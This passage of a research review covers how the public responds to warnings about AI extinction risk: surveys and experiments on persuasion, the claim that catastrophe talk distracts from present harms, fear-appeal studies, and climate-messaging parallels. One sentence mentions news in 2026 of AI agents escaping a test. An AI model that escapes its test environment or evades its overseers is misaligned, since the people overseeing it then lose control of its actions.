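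Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked attendees before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 89 attendees, out of about 180, whose answers were compared, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Objections evidently don't always reverse the effect of an argument, at least when a practised advocate is there to answer them.

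Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the objections, but two people are too few to establish a pattern.

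The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% of the 89 people already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares, who was measuring the effect of his own talk. The survey also offered ranges rather than exact percentages, so a move from 59% to 61% crossed into the next range and counted as a rise of 20 points.

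Outside a survey, people usually hear objections from someone who wants the argument to fail. Tests that present only the warning therefore probably overstate how much it would persuade people in a public debate. People may also be right to lower their estimate of the risk if the objections are good, which matters to anyone who aims to inform.

### Articles, videos and reading packets

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch advocacy group, tested existing news articles and videos in ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched one item, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

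These surveys had no control group, and demand effects are likely because people answered the same question about extinction just before and just after the item. The group also counted the people who moved AI up their list of likely causes of extinction or added it, and their share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on the item. This measure treats a fall in AI's ranking the same as no change, so it can't show harm, and even random answers would produce some successes. A follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, tested more items and added a 0–10 scale of concern, again asking people before and after.

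A 2026 study found that a warning about AI catastrophe can make people more negative about AI without clearly changing whether they think humans might lose control of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles on catastrophic and other severe risks. Afterwards, readers took a darker view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinion on AI's effect on society had moved than if it hadn't, and 37 times more likely for safety testing. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, but the researchers had asked different questions about it before and after, which may have hidden a real change.

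The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Hou and colleagues randomly gave them either a version that described AI in human terms, such as by saying it "thinks", or one that described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording made almost no detectable difference to their views. Communicators often argue about whether to say that an AI "wants" something, but a text's content seems to matter more than such wording, at least in a single sitting.

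A survey experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 American adults had an untreated comparison group, which the studies of the Doomsday packet and the news items lacked. Everyone read a brief definition of AI, and researchers randomly assigned them to read nothing more, a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, or a similar one on its benefits. On scales from 1 to 7, the article on risks lowered support for further development by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised support for development by only 0.24 and had no clear effect on support for regulation.

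Those are substantial effects for one article, but it dealt mostly with risks such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so a warning about extinction might have a larger or smaller effect. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group read no article, so its hurried respondents stayed in the sample, and that difference could account for part of the measured effect.

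Randomised tests of extinction messages are rarer. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment in which some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read it. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) also tested doomsday narratives, but to see whether they distracted people from present dangers.

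### The claim that extinction messages cannot mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, drew the most discouraging conclusion for anyone who wants to talk about extinction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they ran a MaxDiff test with 1,063 Americans to find which of 18 messages on six themes were most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person judged 15 sets of four messages.

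Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. People more often rejected the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public, and that campaigns should start with harms people already see.

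A MaxDiff ranking can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't show whether any of the messages works. People can also misjudge what would persuade them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) cites earlier research in which ratings of the quality of political messages did not necessarily match how persuasive the messages were. The music argument in the AI Impacts poll is a small example of the same problem.

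A theme's score also depends heavily on the wording of its three messages. The mental health theme did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. The extinction theme might also have scored higher or lower with three different messages.

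Rankings also depend on what else is on the list. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies and builds decision-making tools, had people rate 16 concerns about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, but none of these was among the six themes in the MaxDiff test.

Some of the paper's findings support a narrower conclusion. The summary describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic risk, did better than inequality, which is much closer to daily life. The problem may therefore be extinction, or these three messages about it, rather than catastrophe in general. Jobs, the top-ranked theme, may have trouble mobilising people too. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own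 to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI's risks; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have an interest in finding a strategy that campaigns can use, but they aren't obviously biased against extinction messages, since they accept that the danger is real and say that early warnings of it moved them to act.

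They also have evidence from outside the test, in internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through three years of prominent warnings, while news of suicides linked to chatbots set off a large rise in searches, including searches for AI regulation. They explain this partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested that explanation on messages about AI. Jain also found that few of the voters who expect extinction rank AI among their top issues. These findings suggest that warnings of extinction had not built a mass movement by late 2025, but not that they cannot build one. The events of 2026 don't settle that question, because extinction warnings and news of AI agents escaping a test reached the public in the same few months.

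A direct test would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs or an unrelated subject and then count how many sign a real petition. Measuring only their opinions would not be enough. Recent experiments on how well AI systems persuade people raised petition signing by about 20 percentage points, but found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

Campaigners may be able to combine themes. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that both conservatives and liberals responded well to a narrative that begins with issues such as jobs and harm to children and ends with catastrophe.

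### Why the results seem to conflict

| Test | When | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | 2023 | 500 Americans and Dutch | Before and after a news item | Chance of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 500 Americans (main poll) | Before and after a short argument | p(doom) rose by about 1.3 points |
| Mock news articles | May 2024 | About 3,000 Americans | Random groups, one with no article | Risk article cut support for AI development by 0.67 on a 7-point scale |
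| Wilson | 2025 | 100 Americans | People's own account of how a text affected them | 79% said they were more concerned |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,063 Americans | Messages against each other | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Hou and colleagues | January–May 2026 | 97 Americans (Doomsday packet) | Before and after reading | Darker view of AI's effect on society; loss of control inconclusive |
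| Kestin and Soares | March 2026 | 89 people at a talk | Before and after the event | Average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

The results that seem to conflict most are from the MaxDiff test, where the extinction message ranked last, and the surveys in which people rated extinction as more likely after a warning. They can both be right, because a message that ranks last can still have an effect.

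The size of the rise varies for other reasons. AI Impacts' participants read one short argument, while the Harvard audience spent an hour with a skilled speaker. The questions also differed. The Existential Risk Observatory asked about extinction within a century. AI Impacts also counted a loss of power and set no deadline, and Kestin and Soares told people to assume that companies would face little interference. These differences in wording may partly explain why the three groups started from such different averages. Wilson's 79% is far higher than AI Impacts' 20%, but it is the share of people who said a text had affected them, which is much easier to say than to show by giving a different number.

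All seven tests ended before the headlines of September 2026, and five ended before the year began. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on 8,255 people, but the institute finished testing its messages in August 2024. Many people have since come to see AI as risky, which is what some of these messages were designed to achieve. In a survey that the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) published in July, between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw at least some risk to society from AI. A message that only calls AI risky now has few people left to convince, but the case for a particular danger, such as loss of control, may still be new to much of the audience.

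None of the seven tests included a follow-up with the same people weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If half of its own 6.8-point rise persisted, 3.4 points would remain. Demand effects may also account for an unknown part of the original rise.

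## Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms?

Critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography. If they are right, a campaign could succeed in raising concern about catastrophe and still leave the public worse protected.

### What the critics claim

The editors of *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms. They wrote that the idea of AI as an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They added that the idea also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that Price and Connelly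 (2023) quoted in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*.

Alex Hanna, a researcher on the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They called the danger of extinction imaginary and accused company laboratories of using bad science to misdirect regulators. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender was still arguing in May 2026 that companies were pointing people towards speculative dangers and away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

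Part of this disagreement is about the risk itself. If there is no risk of extinction from AI, any attention to it is wasted, even if it displaces nothing. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would probably think the warnings are worth some distraction from present harms. Research on audiences can't settle how large the risk is, but it can test whether the distraction happens.

The claim has three versions, which need different evidence:

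- **Individual worry:** people who hear about extinction become less worried about present harms.
- **Media and political attention:** stories and bills about catastrophe take up space and time that present harms would otherwise get.
- **Money and research effort:** funders and scientists move from present harms to catastrophe.

One version of the claim can be true without the others. An editor might drop a story about biased hiring software to make room for one about extinction without making any reader less worried about bias. Hanna, Bender and *Nature*'s editors were mostly concerned with public debate and regulation, whereas the best experiment so far measures individuals' worry.

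### Three experiments on individual worry

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran that experiment three times in 2024, with 10,800 participants. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

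One group saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Other groups saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so they added separate questions about each.

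The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
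| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting the data. If none of the 69 effects existed, about three or four p-values would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for this.

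The existential headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate risks rose in six of those seven estimates, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. Only the rise in Study 1 remains clear after the adjustment, so there is also only weak evidence that warnings of catastrophe increase concern about present harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, when participants rated how serious immediate harms would be. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the threshold to dismiss the result. Study 3 used the same question and found a rise of 0.11 points. The gap between the two results is larger than chance would usually produce. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, whereas Study 3's participants were American and rated all of them.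 Either difference might have contributed to the gap. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which is compatible with no effect.

### What the missing effect establishes

A study can miss a real fall if it has low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect of that size. The main article reports no power calculation, but its figures allow a rough check. An effect of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. Study 3 therefore makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points in perceived impact unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. A fall of 0.2 would be slight on a ten-point scale, but it would be more than half the size of the 0.31-point rise that the same headlines produced in AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks, measured on a scale of the same length.

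Ratings are also an imperfect test of distraction because a participant can give both biased software and extinction an 8 out of 10. If distraction changes priorities, it should appear when people rank the dangers or decide which petition to sign. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and petition signatures in the earlier studies, but their main article concentrates on the ratings. The choice of measure matters because concern and salience can differ widely, as they did in Jain's survey.

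In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. This is more cautious than the study's title and fits the evidence better, because participants saw five headlines in one sitting, and people who hear warnings for months might respond differently.

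Study 3 was partly a replication by the same researchers, but no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, treats their result as evidence against a simple version of the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms. The review leaves open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

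### The finite pool of worry

The idea that one fear displaces another is older than the dispute about AI. In the 1990s, the psychologist Elke Weber developed the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. According to this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. It seemed to fit the 2008 recession, when economic worries appeared to displace concern about climate change.

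COVID-19 was a much harder test, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly and affected almost everyone. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

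Public discussion changed far more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) reported in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that sharing of climate content on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then dropped again.

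Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) examined both worry and attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, describes the evidence as mixed and cites studies in which climate worry did fall during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

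Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry because they had known about it for so long. Worries about AI are newer and may be easier to displace. But extinction and biased software are both dangers of AI, so a warning about one may make people warier of AI in general. The rise in Study 1 fits that explanation, as does the more negative view of AI's effect on society among readers of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet.

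The pandemic research makes it more plausible that warnings of catastrophe crowd out attention to present harms than that they crowd out worry about them. But it doesn't show which subjects lose attention. A front-page story about AI catastrophe might equally replace one about football or one about biased software.

### News coverage, laws and money

A survey experiment can't show what an editor would have printed or a legislator would have proposed if nobody had warned of extinction. Researchers choose the headlines that participants see, but distraction in the media happens earlier, when editors decide what to print. Studying it requires records of what newspapers, legislatures and funders did, and a reasonable guess at what they would have done without the warnings.

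Even counting news stories can mislead. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI's dangers in one year, 80 of them on present harms, and 200 the next year, 120 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms has grown by half, but its share has fallen from 80% to 60%. People who think warnings of catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms could cite the smaller share, and people who disagree could cite the larger number of stories. Neither figure would show whether the warnings caused the change, since the release of a powerful new AI system could increase coverage of both present harms and catastrophe.

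Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction claim into steps and looked for evidence on each. One step is critics' claim that talk of existential risk increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people worry about extinction. They also note that company executives have dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down.

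Swoboda and colleagues cite legislation as evidence that politicians kept acting on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement, among other things. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. An international summit in Britain in November 2023 is a better example for the critics, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic or existential dangers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global threats.

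They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though anyone can check their reasoning. The main weakness of their argument is that it shows only that present harms still get attention. Critics could answer that those harms would have got more without the warnings of catastrophe. For example, California's legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have used that time.

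Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and critic of exaggerated claims about AI, used to argue that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, and has since said he was wrong. He now thinks campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His change of mind is notable because he had no stake in defending extinction warnings, but it is still a political judgement rather than a measurement.

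There is less evidence about funding. In 2021, the Ford Foundation, a large American charity, granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction became prominent, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. It also increased its annual support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. These grants are evidence against the idea that such groups would quickly lose funding. But they come from one funder, which may have decided on them before the warnings. They also don't show whether young researchers who might have studied bias chose to work on catastrophe instead.

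How much the two concerns compete also depends on the remedy. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction too. But some remedies help with only one kind of harm, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose which harm to address. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which some people worried about existential risk would consider ineffective against it.

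### Distraction in the other direction

Talk of present harms could also make people less concerned about catastrophe. Some people who fear extinction complain that disputes over bias have made American politicians distrust the word "safety" and so dismiss warnings about loss of control as well.

One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study saw only headlines about immediate risks but also rated existential risks, so the design could test whether reading about immediate risks changes individuals' concern about existential ones. The main article doesn't report coefficients for this comparison, but other researchers could calculate them from the public data. They can't be inferred from the results for the existential headlines, because the effect may differ between the two directions.

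The answer may depend on which present harm people hear about. Hanna and Bender compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions, and say that the models cannot reason. A reader who accepts this has good reason to doubt that such a system could ever escape human control. A story about a chatbot that manipulates a lonely teenager also describes a present harm, but it may lead the reader to think that AI is powerful and hard to control.

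## When do fear and hope lead to action?

Someone frightened by a warning about AI may call a legislator or avoid the subject. Psychologists have studied these two responses since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat to get people to act against it.

### Acting on the danger or on the fear

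Kim Witte, a communication researcher, published the best-known account in 1992 and called it the extended parallel process model. It has three steps:

1. People judge the threat. They ask how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to reach them (susceptibility). If either seems low, they feel little fear and pay no more attention.
2. If the threat seems high, they become afraid and judge their efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
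3. If the answer to both is yes, they act against the danger. If not, they act against the fear instead.

People can act against their fear by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. For example, a driver who reads a frightening warning about texting at the wheel may decide that he can text safely, according to *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*.

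Suppose the entire text of a leaflet is "AI could kill everyone within ten years, including you". Many readers will think the chance is tiny and won't consider what to do about it. A reader who believes it will look for something to do, find nothing, and be left trying to relieve the fear, perhaps by deciding that the companies are exaggerating or that worrying is pointless. Neither reader acts, so an observer can't tell which one never believed the leaflet and which one believed it and then dismissed it.

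Now suppose the leaflet adds that Congress has a bill before it to ban superintelligence, and asks readers to ring their representative this week. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled such a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Self-efficacy is easy to establish, since a call takes a few minutes, but response efficacy is much harder. A reader may doubt that the bill can pass while the president calls extinction fears a hoax, or may expect companies in other countries to carry on regardless. One call also changes almost nothing, so the reader has to believe that many other people are ringing too, which is collective efficacy. Unless the leaflet gives true and specific answers to these doubts, Witte's model predicts the same defensive reaction as before, even though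 readers now have something to do.

### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. An effect of that size means the average person who saw the frightening message scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group, instead of the 50% expected if the message had no effect.

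| Type of message | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About health | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | 202 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |

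Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without, but this comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways. The 21 samples that compared strong with moderate fear showed no clear benefit from making a message more frightening (the difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). Describing how everyone could die may therefore add little to a message that already says they could.

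Tannenbaum and colleagues also reported that they could identify no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that no category of message, action or audience had an average effect clearly below zero. Some individual experiments did find that they backfired. In a 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, those who received the more frightening message did far worse than the others (an effect of −1.57). Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular warning about AI won't backfire.

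Other researchers read the evidence less favourably. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses. Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* (2013) included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did. In these, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, which would mean that fear without efficacy doesn't work at all. Practitioners also disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that America's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

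Some of this disagreement may come from assuming that readers have no sense of efficacy when a message doesn't mention it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) point out in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that people then rely on their own experience and beliefs. For example, a smoker who reads a warning without advice already knows that quitting would help. Few people have any experience of reducing the risk from misaligned AI, so a warning about it that recommends no action may do worse than the 0.21 in the table.

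Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, looking only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals worked better when they explained that the recommended action was effective. Telling people they were capable of taking it made no detectable difference. The finding isn't independent of the earlier one, because the two analyses share many studies and Albarracín worked on both. If it carries over to AI, a campaigner should say more about why a phone call would help than about how easy it is to make.

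Effects on behaviour are less certain than effects on attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour, and that one found that adding a fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, messages that stressed how severe a threat was but not the audience's own risk had clear effects on attitudes and intentions but not on behaviour. Warnings of extinction can easily have this weakness, because extinction is obviously severe and listeners' doubts are about whether it will happen.

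This research is hard to apply to AI mainly because most of it concerns personal health. A vaccination protects the person who gets it even if nobody else gets one, whereas a person who calls a legislator about AI gains nothing unless many others call too. If enough others do call, that person gains just as much by staying silent. The research includes only thirteen samples on the environment and society, too few to show how much the temptation to leave action to others weakens a fear appeal. The result on one-time actions is more encouraging for campaigners, because one call about a named bill is more like a vaccination than like years of activism.

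### Do people reject reminders of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues used terror management theory to explain the weak response to extinction messages. According to the theory, people manage their fear of death by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. When reminded of death, they first push the thought away or dispute the information, and later defend their worldview and self-esteem. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect most people to dismiss a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

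The classic experiment asks some participants to write about their own death and others to write about something harmless, such as watching television. In a 1994 study by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had written about death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Burke, Martens and Faucher pooled 277 experiments on reminders of death in *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (2010) and found a moderately large average effect.

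Large replications have not found this effect. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the 1994 study in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no effect, whether or not the theory's originators had advised the laboratory. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) also found none in two preregistered experiments. Defenders of the theory objected that some of the *Many Labs 4* laboratories had recruited too few people, and reported that the effect appeared when they analysed only the larger samples. But if journals mostly published successful experiments, a pool of 277 experiments could show an effect that doesn't exist.

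Tannenbaum and colleagues tested terror management theory on actual warnings, 89 of which mentioned death, and none of its three predictions held. The one hint in its favour came from outcomes measured on the same day as the message, where messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16, against 0.34 for the rest. That gap of 0.18 has a margin of error of about 0.15. Immediate defences against the thought of death could explain it, but so could subject matter, since warnings that mention death often cover different topics from those that don't. Even the messages that mentioned death moved people in the intended direction on average. The theory is therefore a poor reason to predict that people will reject a message about extinction, though they may well dislike hearing it.

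### Doom and hope about the climate

Climate researchers have tested frightening and hopeful messages about a problem that needs collective action. In the largest test, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change. Others described successful collective action, reported the scientific consensus or asked participants to write a letter to someone in a future generation.

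Different interventions worked best for different outcomes. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief in it most, by 2.3%. Writing the letter raised policy support most, by 2.6%. The doom text increased information sharing on social media most, by 12.1%. The fourth measure, tree planting, required effort. Participants could work through a tedious number-spotting task, and each page they finished paid for a real tree. None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several, including the doom text, reduced it. Tiredness may explain some of the reduction, since some interventions, such as writing a letter, already took effort.

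A campaign seeking shares would have chosen the doom text, but nothing on the list would have helped it get more trees planted. Similarly, a frightening video about AI may spread widely without prompting anyone to call a legislator. However, participants planted trees by completing a dull task, which is not political action, so the result doesn't show that fear would reduce calls.

A bleak ending can also make people less willing to believe the warning. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave 97 students an article on global warming that ended either with catastrophe or with possible solutions. After reading the catastrophic ending, students became more sceptical of global warming if they strongly believed that the world is just. The study was small, but it suggests that offering a solution can affect whether people accept the problem as well as what they do about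 it.

Hope can weaken people's motivation to act. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested an optimistic message about progress in limiting carbon emissions. Readers felt more hopeful, but they also saw less risk and felt less distress, which weakened their motivation to cut emissions. This kind of hope reassures people that the problem is shrinking without them. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished it from hope based on action. Americans who were hopeful because they saw people acting were more supportive of climate policy and more willing to act politically, while those who trusted God or nature to take care of the problem were less so. These are correlations, and people who already campaign may see more action around them.

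The same news about AI can support either kind of hope. A listener who knows that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development could conclude that the people in charge have the problem under control. To offer hope based on action, a communicator would have to add that the companies have mostly agreed only in principle, and that a law could hold them to it. Promising that researchers will find a technical solution in time would also be reassurance, and the promise would be poorly supported. According to SmarterArticles, Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

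### Distress and fatalism about AI

Fear appeals frighten people more than they persuade them. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that, in the 71 samples that measured fear, the messages raised it by a standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. If warnings about AI work similarly, they will frighten many people who then do nothing about it. People may still prefer to know about a danger they can't easily reduce, but a campaign should count their distress as a harm.

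There is little good evidence on how much distress warnings of AI catastrophe cause. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence* (Alkhalifah and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 people and reported that 96% had a fear of death connected with AI. The figure is probably that high because of the questionnaire, since far smaller shares of people in large polls say they are very concerned about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% of students felt daunted by the future. This result appeared alongside worries about finding work, so it can't be counted as fear of extinction.

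The survey is more useful on fatalism, the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome. Respondents tended to see AI as something that happens to them, and 42% thought its developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Someone with these views may believe a warning and still see no point in responding. Under Witte's model, a more frightening warning would make this worse, but an example of public pressure changing a company's behaviour might help.

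People who lack confidence in a collective response may also look for a private one. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the BBC that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. Rural property might help during disorder, but it wouldn't protect anyone from extinction.

### Why so much fear has produced so little action

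SmarterArticles, an unsigned blog, compares the fear people report with what they do. It cites an October 2025 YouGov survey in which 53% of 1,770 American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London. The campaign group PauseAI described the march as the largest protest ever organised specifically around AI safety.

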